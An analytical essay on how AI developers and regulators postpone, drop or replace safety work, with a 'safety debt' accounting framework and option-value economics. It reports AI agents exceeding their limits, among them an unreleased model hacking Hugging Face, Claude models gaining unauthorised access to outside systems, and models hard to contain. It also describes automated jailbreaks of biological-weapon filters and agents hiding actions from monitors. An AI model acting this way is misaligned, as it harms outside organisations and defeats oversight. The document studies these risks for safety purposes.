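AI companies decide in private when to do most of their safety work. Outsiders learn of a delay only if it breaks a public promise or an established custom, or if employees talk to journalists. Most of the documented cases involve OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but that doesn't mean these three postpone the most, because a company that promises nothing can put off the same work without anyone noticing.

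Developers have finished some of the postponed work late, dropped some and replaced some with other measures. Outsiders can measure the delay when developers finish late, but dropped work has no end date. When developers replace the work, it is hard to tell whether anything is still outstanding.

### Less time for testing at OpenAI

By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers with a new model from months to days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change reckless. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter.

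Long tests were OpenAI's custom rather than a promise. GPT-4 may also set too high a benchmark for testing later models, because it was a bigger step than most of them. The size of the cut in testing is therefore uncertain, and no clear public evidence shows that it led to any particular harm.

Four days after the report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned automated tests that could keep up with frequent model updates, alongside deeper reviews. Automation works well for tests that a program can mark, but it doesn't help much with tests that need people and time. For example, Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

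Anthropic's experience suggests that extra time improves evaluations. In 2024 it finished a round three days after a three-month deadline, and judged the results better because its teams had more time to draw out what the models could do. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work, according to Anthropic (2026). But the longer interval also gives a model's abilities more time to change before the next evaluation.

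### Work finished late

In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model they released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without one, apparently violating that promise and others it had made at international summits (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). About three weeks later, Google published a six-page model card, a short summary of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager", according to Fortune.

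Google postponed its detailed technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on the grounds that the model was still a preview. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it promised to publish the report once the 2.5 series became generally available. Google published a longer report in late June, about three months after the public first got access to the model. That August, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Google replied that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute, as Fortune (2025) reported.

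If Google's account is right, it tested the model on time and postponed only the publication. That is a smaller failing than skipping the tests, but outsiders still had little information to check Google's conclusions against while people were using the model. The delay doesn't seem to have become a habit, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day that model came out.

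Anthropic's delays are easier to date because it has published safety goals with deadlines since February 2026. One project was to find out how its main work would run under extreme security, including on isolated networks. The first phase, a list of the necessary parts with rough costs and timelines, was due on 15 May 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September. It wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that the same resources would do more for safety in a broad programme of smaller security improvements.

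The company met the new deadline, although it put off the physical security part in favour of other work. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. If the project changed its mind, the delay of four and a half months also postponed the useful discovery that isolated networks were more feasible than it had thought.

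Anthropic's other goals had mixed results.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a further dated goal |
| Build a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights | 30 September 2026 | Finished on time |
| Check training data and Claude's behaviour against Anthropic's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
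| Find ways around its own safeguards as well as outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic stopped a routine check of training data because it had found nothing that existing reviews missed. But the check was designed to find only serious inconsistencies that Claude could detect, so it could have missed subtler ones. Anthropic also acknowledged testing its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended.

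Anthropic grades its own progress toward its goals and says that it redacts the public version of them (Anthropic, 2026). METR, an evaluation group that saw material withheld from one of Anthropic's risk reports, thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### A delay written into European law

Lawmakers also postpone safety work. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as software that screens job applicants, and a year later for AI built into products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

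An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and to 2 August 2028 for the products, a delay of 12 months (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. This is a fairly strong reason to wait, because a company that builds its controls before the standards exist may have to rebuild them. The delay also leaves people such as job applicants without the protections for longer. Unlike most company delays, this one has a new deadline that the companies can't change on their own.

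### Work dropped

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024, after the team's leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left, OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across other research groups.

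Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team's computing budget had never come close to the promised share. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* also describes his earlier disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about safety strategy. The pledge set no yearly amounts, so outsiders had no interim target to check. It was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the amount pledged would have become a smaller part of the total as the company grew.

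In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a more general promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was first published in September 2023 and set the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised that the company would not train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which removed that promise, also made protection against theft by hostile states a recommendation for the whole industry, with no date for Anthropic to meet it. The old policy would have required that protection for more capable models.

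Anthropic's reasons were that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argued that pausing while less careful competitors continued could make the world less safe.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote in the old policy let it relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They also pointed out that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard. In April 2026 the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate,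 but this gives outsiders much less assurance than a duty to pause would.

Anthropic defined its early safeguard levels in detail but deliberately left those from ASL-4 upwards largely undefined until it had a better idea of what more capable models would be like. This is close to a real-options argument for waiting. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company may have abandoned an early commitment about ASL-4 when it released Claude Opus 4. Waiting made sense if Anthropic would learn what safeguards to require. It did learn more about the models, but its tests stayed ambiguous, and in 2026 it removed the undefined levels from the policy without having fully specified them.

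### Work replaced by something else

Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The document had to identify the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said it was getting harder to be confident. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models that capable.

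Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, under which AI would have to compress two years of past progress into one. Anthropic no longer had to write an affirmative case. The dates are weak evidence that the company raised the threshold to avoid writing one, because it had probably begun such a large rewrite well before it assessed Opus 4.6.

Anthropic has replaced the old requirement with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and explain why the company decided to proceed. In some ways this is more work. But an affirmative case had to show that Anthropic had dealt with the risks. Williams and Freund observe that the company could now report an unacceptably high risk and still justify deployment.

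OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical weapons. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI would deal with them mainly through its terms of use and by monitoring for violations after release. This postpones the work until some people may already have been harmed.

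The same framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk doesn't rise. A safeguard that OpenAI intends to build could therefore become optional because of another company's release.

### When training waits for safety

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also postponed some work on more powerful models so that safety work could catch up. An unreleased OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and then Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet.

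OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model it rates Critical. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach that level for hacking. It promised more secure research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. The new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

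Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, but OpenAI called that standard an aspiration. The company was therefore still working out what to require for training after its first Critical model existed.

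In November, Anthropic went further and delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment work. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to other projects, including alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it if progress was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

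A week earlier, Mills (2026) described the debate inside both companies in an Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Internal tests had shown that the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

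OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead, that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

These accounts are evidence that safety work has fallen behind the models, but they don't show that anyone postponed a particular task. Researchers may have started on time and found the problem too hard. To tell whether a task was postponed or proved too hard, an outsider would need internal plans and staffing records, which the companies don't publish.

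### What a staged release can teach

Developers sometimes release a model in stages because they can't do all the safety work beforehand. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, holding back the largest while it and outside researchers watched for misuse of the smaller ones. OpenAI delayed the full release to do safety work first, so this isn't an example of postponed safety work.

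Real use can also show which safeguards are missing. After finding coordinated attempts to use its models for espionage, Anthropic concluded that it needed to look for patterns across many users as well as block individual answers. Testers working alone before release would have struggled to reproduce such a campaign. Anthropic now aims to have a system that looks for these patterns with little or no human help by January 2027.

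Anthropic also used attacks on working safeguards to measure its own methods. Between April and September 2026, it paid outsiders who found ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then tested an automated attacker on the same eight questions, against three generations of filters. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

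A developer learns from deployment only if it keeps records and reviews them. Anthropic lets many customers have their data deleted immediately, but says that doing this for everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse and learn from real use. A company that released a model early and also postponed monitoring would lose much of the benefit of releasing in stages.

Staged release also limits the danger only if the early stages are safe. The model that hacked Hugging Face had not been released. Even so, until October 2026 one of Anthropic's published goals let staff use a new model internally before the company had finished its alignment audit, as long as it finished the audit within "a reasonable period of time".

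## What would count as principal and interest in AI safety work?

The dates on which Anthropic finished a security study and Google published a technical report show how late the work was, but not the consequences of the delay or how much work remains. To measure a debt, somebody has to define what the finished work would have been. Engineers who build safety-critical software can often do this because they write down their safety requirements and can count the ones they haven't met.

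### Safety debt in drone software

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018), in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, introduced "safety debt" as a form of technical debt. They were building Dronology, a system that controls small drones in emergencies, in short rounds of development called sprints. They defined safety debt as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that get a working version out before it meets its safety requirements.

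Early sprints let several drones fly at once. One safety requirement was that they always stay at least three metres apart, but collision avoidance the team could trust needed several more rounds of work. To continue field tests, the team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes. The ban left the principal unchanged, since the team still had to build the collision avoidance. It reduced the danger in the meantime but ruled out some flights.

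The team handled another problem by limiting what the system would do. Some of the system's intended users wanted to launch drones from a boat. Landing on a boat is much harder than taking off from one, because the boat moves and satellite positioning is inaccurate. The team allowed launches but sent returning drones to a safe place on the river bank. Putting off the difficult work created no safety debt, because the system didn't offer boat landings.

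Written requirements also make the principal easier to estimate. Before a public demonstration of a river rescue, the team planned 42 points of effort (a rough unit that programmers use to compare tasks) for development and 48 for testing. An estimate of development alone would have missed more than half the planned work.

But a team can only count the requirements it has thought of. Dronology's developers had spent about 80 person-hours looking for hazards at the start of the project. They had also built, tested and often used a feature that let a human operator take control of a drone. Then a new operator took over with the throttle fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team added this previously unlisted hazard to its list, with operator training as a stopgap, and was still looking for a better solution when Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser wrote about it.

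### Putting a return on AI ethics

*The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for companies to justify spending on AI ethics. It adds up three kinds of return: money earned or saved, a better reputation, and new capabilities, which it treats as real options.

In their toy example, a company with revenues of $100 million spends $1 million on a platform for managing AI risks. Next year the platform saves it from a $6 million fine, the most that the draft of the EU's AI Act would have allowed. Avoiding the fine is worth $5.4 million today after discounting, a return of 440%. Favourable press coverage raises the return to 485%. The company then finds that for another $0.3 million it can use the platform to save $0.5 million in software testing. This adds $0.15 million after discounting and costs, but the overall return drops to 385% because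 the extra spending has a lower return than the original investment.

The example has little to do with option pricing. The testing saving is certain, so the right to decline it has no value. The fine is also assumed to be certain, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If the company had only a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum fine, the platform would save an expected $0.54 million and lose 46% of its cost before any benefit to reputation. Harm to the public counts only if it leads to a fine, bad publicity or some other cost to the company. Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge that no data support the framework yet.

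*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, 2026) is a review that links technical debts in AI systems to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities, and collects 34 guidelines for preventing, finding and reducing them. It is meant to make the debts visible to engineers, which is useful before anyone tries to price them.

### Principal, interest and exposure

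Wallich and Douglas, in a 2026 position paper, define AI safety debt more generally as the cost of closing the gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one its safety claims require. A safety claim is a statement, explicit or assumed, that must be true for a deployment to be acceptable. For the AI developer that put off testing whether its model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network, the claim is that the model can't help much with such an attack. The gap is the missing test and any safeguards its result would show to be necessary.

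The principal is the cost of closing a gap in AI safety work. The interest is how much that cost grows while the gap stays open. The exposure is the probability of harm during that time multiplied by the size of the harm.

Wallich and Douglas use "interest" as Guo and colleagues do, not for the extra work that untidy code causes each month. Suppose a safeguard would take 100 person-days today and 130 in a year, because by then more products will depend on the unprotected model. The interest is 30 person-days. If there is also a 2% chance during the year of an accident that would cost £10 million, the exposure is £200,000. (These figures are illustrative, as are the other worked figures in this section unless a source is named.)

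Separating exposure from interest is the most useful part of the scheme. The developer bears the principal and the interest, but much of the exposure may fall on the hospital and its patients. The quantities can also change independently. Dronology's ban on overlapping routes lowered the exposure but did not change the principal. An attacker who learns of a gap raises the exposure without making the repair more expensive.

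Because the definition of a safety claim includes claims that are only assumed, a developer cannot clear its debt by deleting a promise. Dronology's team actually gave up boat landings, whereas a company that drops a written commitment but keeps the same model in use has not changed what must be true for that use to be acceptable.

### Four differences from technical debt

Wallich and Douglas name four ways in which AI safety debt differs from technical debt: capability and context change unpredictably, closing some gaps requires solving open scientific problems, the harm falls on third parties, and adversaries or AI systems may exploit the gaps.

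**Unpredictable change.** The online shop's payment code gets worse mostly when the shop's own programmers add to it, so they have some idea how fast the interest is growing. But a gap in an AI system can widen because the developer swaps in a stronger model or customers connect it to something new. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

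**Unsolved science.** A programmer can estimate the cost of a refactoring because people have done similar jobs before. Nobody has shown how to establish that a highly capable model won't work against its developers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the tests. The principal for such a gap is the cost of a research programme that may fail. A developer can state next year's research budget, but that is only what it will spend on trying. The interest is just as uncertain, and it would be negative if future AI systems made the research cheaper.

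Ordinary technical debt mostly wastes the time of the people who took it on. They notice, complain and sometimes get permission to fix the code. Deferred AI safety work can harm third parties, such as a hospital that uses the AI. The hospital can't see the developer's list of unfinished tests, so the developer doesn't face the same pressure to finish them unless it comes from the law or an insurer.

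A criminal searches for the weakest point in an AI system's safeguards and may exploit it repeatedly, whereas the trouble caused by duplicated code isn't deliberately timed to do the most harm. The past rate of accidents is then a poor guide to the future rate. An AI system that pursues a goal its developers didn't intend could also find and exploit a gap, perhaps with thousands of its copies using the same one at once.

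The last two differences are matters of degree. For example, most lists count a plain-text password as technical debt, and a thief can exploit it and harm customers. Most of the concerns in Tukur's review are security vulnerabilities. The need for unsolved science is a much larger difference, because it can make the principal impossible to estimate reliably, and the principal is normally easier to measure than the interest.

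### A debt card for a chatbot that gets tools

Wallich and Douglas describe a debt with a debt card, using the example of a chatbot that becomes an agent able to use tools. The card below is an illustrative version, with invented entries and figures. A company's chatbot, which at first only answered customers' questions, can now also read their files, send email and make bookings.

| Entry | Chatbot | Agent with tools |
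|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | A person reads each answer before anything happens | Staff can stop a harmful action before it does serious damage |
| Safety approach | Filter on answers, weekly review of a sample | The same |
| Gap | None found | Nobody watches actions as they happen, and staff can't halt the agent quickly |
| Principal | None | 120 person-days, or £60,000 |
| Interest over six months | None | 40 person-days, or £20,000, as customers connect more tools |
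| Exposure over six months | Not estimated | 1% chance of a £20 million loss, or £200,000 |
| When to review | New model or new use | New model, new tool or any incident |

The second row is the same in both columns. The company hasn't cancelled a test or cut its safety budget, but it now has a £60,000 debt because the old claim stopped being true when the chatbot could act without a person reading its answer first. A manager who looked only for missed deadlines would not find this debt.

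The card also shows how much it matters which costs the company counts. If it counts only its own engineering, putting off the safety work for six months costs £20,000, which it might accept in order to launch sooner. That figure leaves out the exposure, which is ten times as large.

The 1% depends partly on whether staff could step in. Wallich and Douglas treat harm as containable if it takes longer to occur than detection and response take together.

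$$T_{\text{harm}} > T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

Suppose the company adds a monitor that notices a bad action within three hours on average, and staff need one more hour to stop the agent and reverse what it did. If the agent books the wrong flight and the customer can cancel free of charge for 24 hours, the harm is containable. If the agent emails private records to a stranger, the damage is done in about a minute. Hiring more staff wouldn't help, because the monitor would still take about three hours to notice the email. The company could hold all outgoing email with attachments for five hours, which is longer than the four hours needed on average to notice and respond, but this would make the product slower and more annoying.

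The average detection time is the wrong number for this test. If the monitor catches most bad emails in three hours but misses one in twenty entirely, a five-hour hold won't stop the ones it misses. An agent that is good at hiding its actions would cause more of these misses.

Anthropic took about seven months to discover one security incident involving its Claude models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it describes four occasions on which the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, which staff identified only in August while assembling material to share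 with METR. Scanning these revealed the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Before the discovery, a debt card for those tests might well have listed the harm as containable, on the assumption that the model had no internet connection and so couldn't reach anyone. The containment test is reliable only if its inputs are correct, and somebody could have checked this mistaken assumption in advance by trying to open a web page.

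### How a safety claim expires

The agent's claim changed because the company gave it tools. A claim can also become invalid while the product stays the same, if it depends on the current model being unable to do something that the next model will be able to do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the company's models as of mid-July. Its argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, notes that the previous report had rated it "very low".

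METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

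METR's review also has limits. METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes its own work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and METR kept all its conclusions.

If METR is right about why risk is low, the claim that it is low will not hold indefinitely, because Anthropic is trying to build more capable models and doing so gradually removes the claim's main support. Better safeguards or alignment evidence would have to replace that support. The work of producing them is the principal, and nobody knows when it will fall due.

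The date matters because the replacement takes time. Suppose the safeguards take nine months of work and the models will outgrow the claim in six. A company that starts today will be exposed for three months, and one that waits for proof that the claim has failed will be exposed for at least nine. It makes sense to start once the claim's remaining life has fallen to the time the work takes, plus a margin for error in both estimates.

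The margin should be wide. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company can't rely much on a threshold to choose a start date if it may have crossed that threshold without knowing. Anthropic also lists a limitation of its own argument about misalignment, which is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

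One way to deal with this is to attach an expiry condition to each claim. Anthropic did something similar in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. A model outside that scope would need a new argument. An expiry condition doesn't help if the claim was wrong from the start. According to ai.rud.is, the August report disclosed that one of the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months.

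### Would better evaluations do more good?

Wallich and Douglas address the objection that better evaluations matter more than better accounts of what developers owe. The objection has plenty of support. Nearly 200 researchers and officials met in Seoul in July 2026, and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the weaknesses in evaluations that they discussed. In some evaluations, a model gets only a fraction of the computing power it would have in real use. Some benchmarks depend on expert graders whom models already outperform.

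A debt card can't correct such errors. If a weak evaluation misses a dangerous ability, the card will show a low exposure and look reassuring. Anthropic's classifier gap couldn't have appeared on any card until somebody found it, just as Dronology's throttle problem couldn't have appeared on the drone team's list.

The objection is convincing as advice about where to spend most of the money, but much weaker as an argument against keeping accounts. An evaluation measures a model on one date. It doesn't establish who has to act on the result, which deployments rely on it, or when to repeat it. Filling in a card might take a day, so it takes little money away from evaluations. A missing evaluation can also be an entry, and should usually come near the top, because it is an epistemic debt that makes the other entries less reliable.

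### Can anyone put numbers on it?

The other objection they consider is that nobody can quantify the costs. This is true of only some entries. The company with the agent can estimate the 120 person-days for monitoring and a stop button about as well as software teams estimate other work, but it has far less evidence for the 1% chance of a £20 million loss.

A rough range can still be enough to decide whether to do the work now. If the exposure is between £100,000 and £5 million, the company should spend the £60,000 now, because even the lowest estimate exceeds that cost (assuming the work would remove nearly all the risk). A range of £2,000 to £200 million is too wide to decide from. Estimates of catastrophic risk are usually closer to the second range, and the people making them often work for the company that wants to launch.

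When the numbers aren't usable, the card still records the claim, the gap and the events that should trigger a review. That is a reasonable case for keeping records, but it only weakly supports using them to set priorities. A manager can see that ten gaps are open but can't tell which to close first, except by separating the containable harms from the rest.

Vague claims are a bigger problem than missing numbers. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Wallich and Douglas measure debt against safety claims, so an imprecise claim makes the debt imprecise too. Dronology's developers could count their debt because they had specified "three metres", but nobody can show that a company has any debt if it says only that it takes safety seriously.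 Wallich and Douglas's definition also covers assumed claims, but somebody has to decide what a deployment assumes, and the company has an incentive to decide that it assumes very little. Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators first publish much more concrete evidence, which could lead to shared standards.

Wallich and Douglas propose a register of safety debts rather than an option price, and a register doesn't contain enough information to calculate one. The principal could serve as the strike price and the review triggers as decision dates, while the containment test gives some idea of whether the downside of waiting is bounded. An option calculation would also need the probabilities of what the developer might learn by waiting, and a reason to believe that the developer would act on bad news.

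## How does the risk of irreversible harm change the value of waiting?

The team with the single-currency module did better to wait a year before rewriting it. News about the company's plans might save it from a wasted rewrite, and nothing worse than some extra work could happen in the meantime. An AI developer that puts off safety work has no such assurance. If criminals use its model to break into a hospital in March, a test in December comes too late. (The worked figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

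### Waiting to spend or waiting to release?

A developer cannot recover the cost of an evaluation, which is a reason to wait before spending the money. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act early, either by doing the safety work at once or by holding the model back until the work is complete. Delay can therefore be cautious if the developer postpones the release, but reckless if the developer postpones the safety work.

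| What the developer postpones | What the delay may save | What the delay may cost |
|---|---|---|
| The tests, while customers use the model | Spending on tests and safeguards that prove unnecessary | Irreversible harm to outsiders |
| The release, while staff do the tests | Irreversible harm, if the tests find a danger | Revenue, and benefits to users |
| Both | Spending on the tests, and harm for the time being | Revenue and benefits, with little learned in return |

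Suppose the tests take six months and cost £500,000, six months of sales would bring in £3 million, and an untested model has a 1% chance of causing a £1 billion loss in that time. Releasing the model now and testing it later brings in the £3 million and may save the £500,000, but it carries an expected loss of £10 million. Testing first gives up the £3 million and avoids that expected loss, provided the tests would find the danger and the developer would act on the result.

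An option argument for delaying a model's release does not support delaying the tests. A developer that holds back the model can still release it next year, but one that releases it and puts off the tests keeps open only the choice of how to spend some staff time.

Pausing development doesn't remove every danger either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates "state hazard", the danger of having a model in use, from "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a stronger one. State hazard builds up every month, while step hazard depends on how much capability increases. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. A developer that stops training new models but leaves an untested one with its customers has not made the hospital any safer.

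### Preserving a choice

Two papers from 1974 set out the economic case for keeping options open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions to develop natural land and argued that efficient policy would generally restrict such development to some extent. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible course too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

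Suppose a government can dam a wooded valley now or in ten years. The dam would bring benefits of 30 in the first decade and 60 in the second. Left wild, the valley is worth 20 in the first decade. In the second it will be worth 10 or 100, with even odds, depending on how much people come to value it. Leaving out discounting, the choices are worth

$$\text{Build now: } 30 + 60 = 90$$

$$\text{Never build: } 20 + (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 100) = 75$$

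$$\text{Wait, then choose: } 20 + (0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 100) = 100$$

A planner who uses the valley's average value of 55 for the second decade would build at once. That planner would expect to build in ten years anyway, because 60 is more than 55, so waiting would be worth only 80. But a planner who expects to learn the valley's value should wait, because they will build later only if that value turns out to be 10.

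The result depends on uncertainty, learning and irreversibility together. If nobody would know more in ten years, waiting would be worth 80 and the government should build now. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, building now would be worth 30 + 80 = 110, and it should build now and decide later whether to keep the dam. Even when all three conditions hold, waiting can forgo too much income. If the dam brought in 45 in the first decade instead of 30, building now would be worth 105, more than waiting.

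In the valley example, learning raises the value of waiting from 80 to 100. Environmental economists call this gain of 20 the quasi-option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares it with the option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for postponed investments. That option value is the amount by which waiting beats building now, which is 10 in the valley. An analyst who used the quasi-option value to measure the advantage of waiting would report twice the true figure.

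Publishing a model's weights resembles building a dam that can't be removed, whereas a developer that offers the model from its own servers can later withdraw access.

### Where the argument weakens

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher explain that the 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a dam, and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount chosen. Other choices are a matter of degree, such as how much forest a government clears or how many customers a developer gives a model to. For cases the 1974 results don't cover, Epstein argued in 1980 that the irreversibility effect fails whenever later benefits depend directly on earlier choices. Gollier and colleagues argued in 2000 that the effect can reverse for people who strongly dislike risk. If such people expect to learn in time to adjust, they may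 feel less need to hold back today.

Narain and colleagues replied that these critics had gone too far, because the critics' conditions guarantee the effect but aren't necessary for it. When they slightly changed one benefit function in a numerical example that others had used to show the effect failing, the effect returned. They found two real exceptions, which they thought were special cases and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one kind of failure more precisely, showing that the effect fails for people who are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

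A simpler exception matters more for safety work. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. A company that holds back a model for six months without testing it learns nothing from the delay, unless somebody else does the research.

### Climate policy, where both forces apply

Climate policy involves both permanent damage and large sunk costs. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed how the two conflict. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves irreversible, but it may also want to buy less pollution-control equipment, in case the equipment proves unnecessary.

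*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a numerical example. Society can pay $2 billion, either now or in ten years, to stop emitting 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year for the first ten years, then either $10 or $30 a year with equal probability. If society waits, it will pay for the policy only if the figure turns out to be $30. The plain NPV of acting now is $0.5 billion.

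| Case | Expected saving from waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the pollutant decays each year | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait, by $0.087 billion |
| 1% decays each year | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act, by $0.162 billion |
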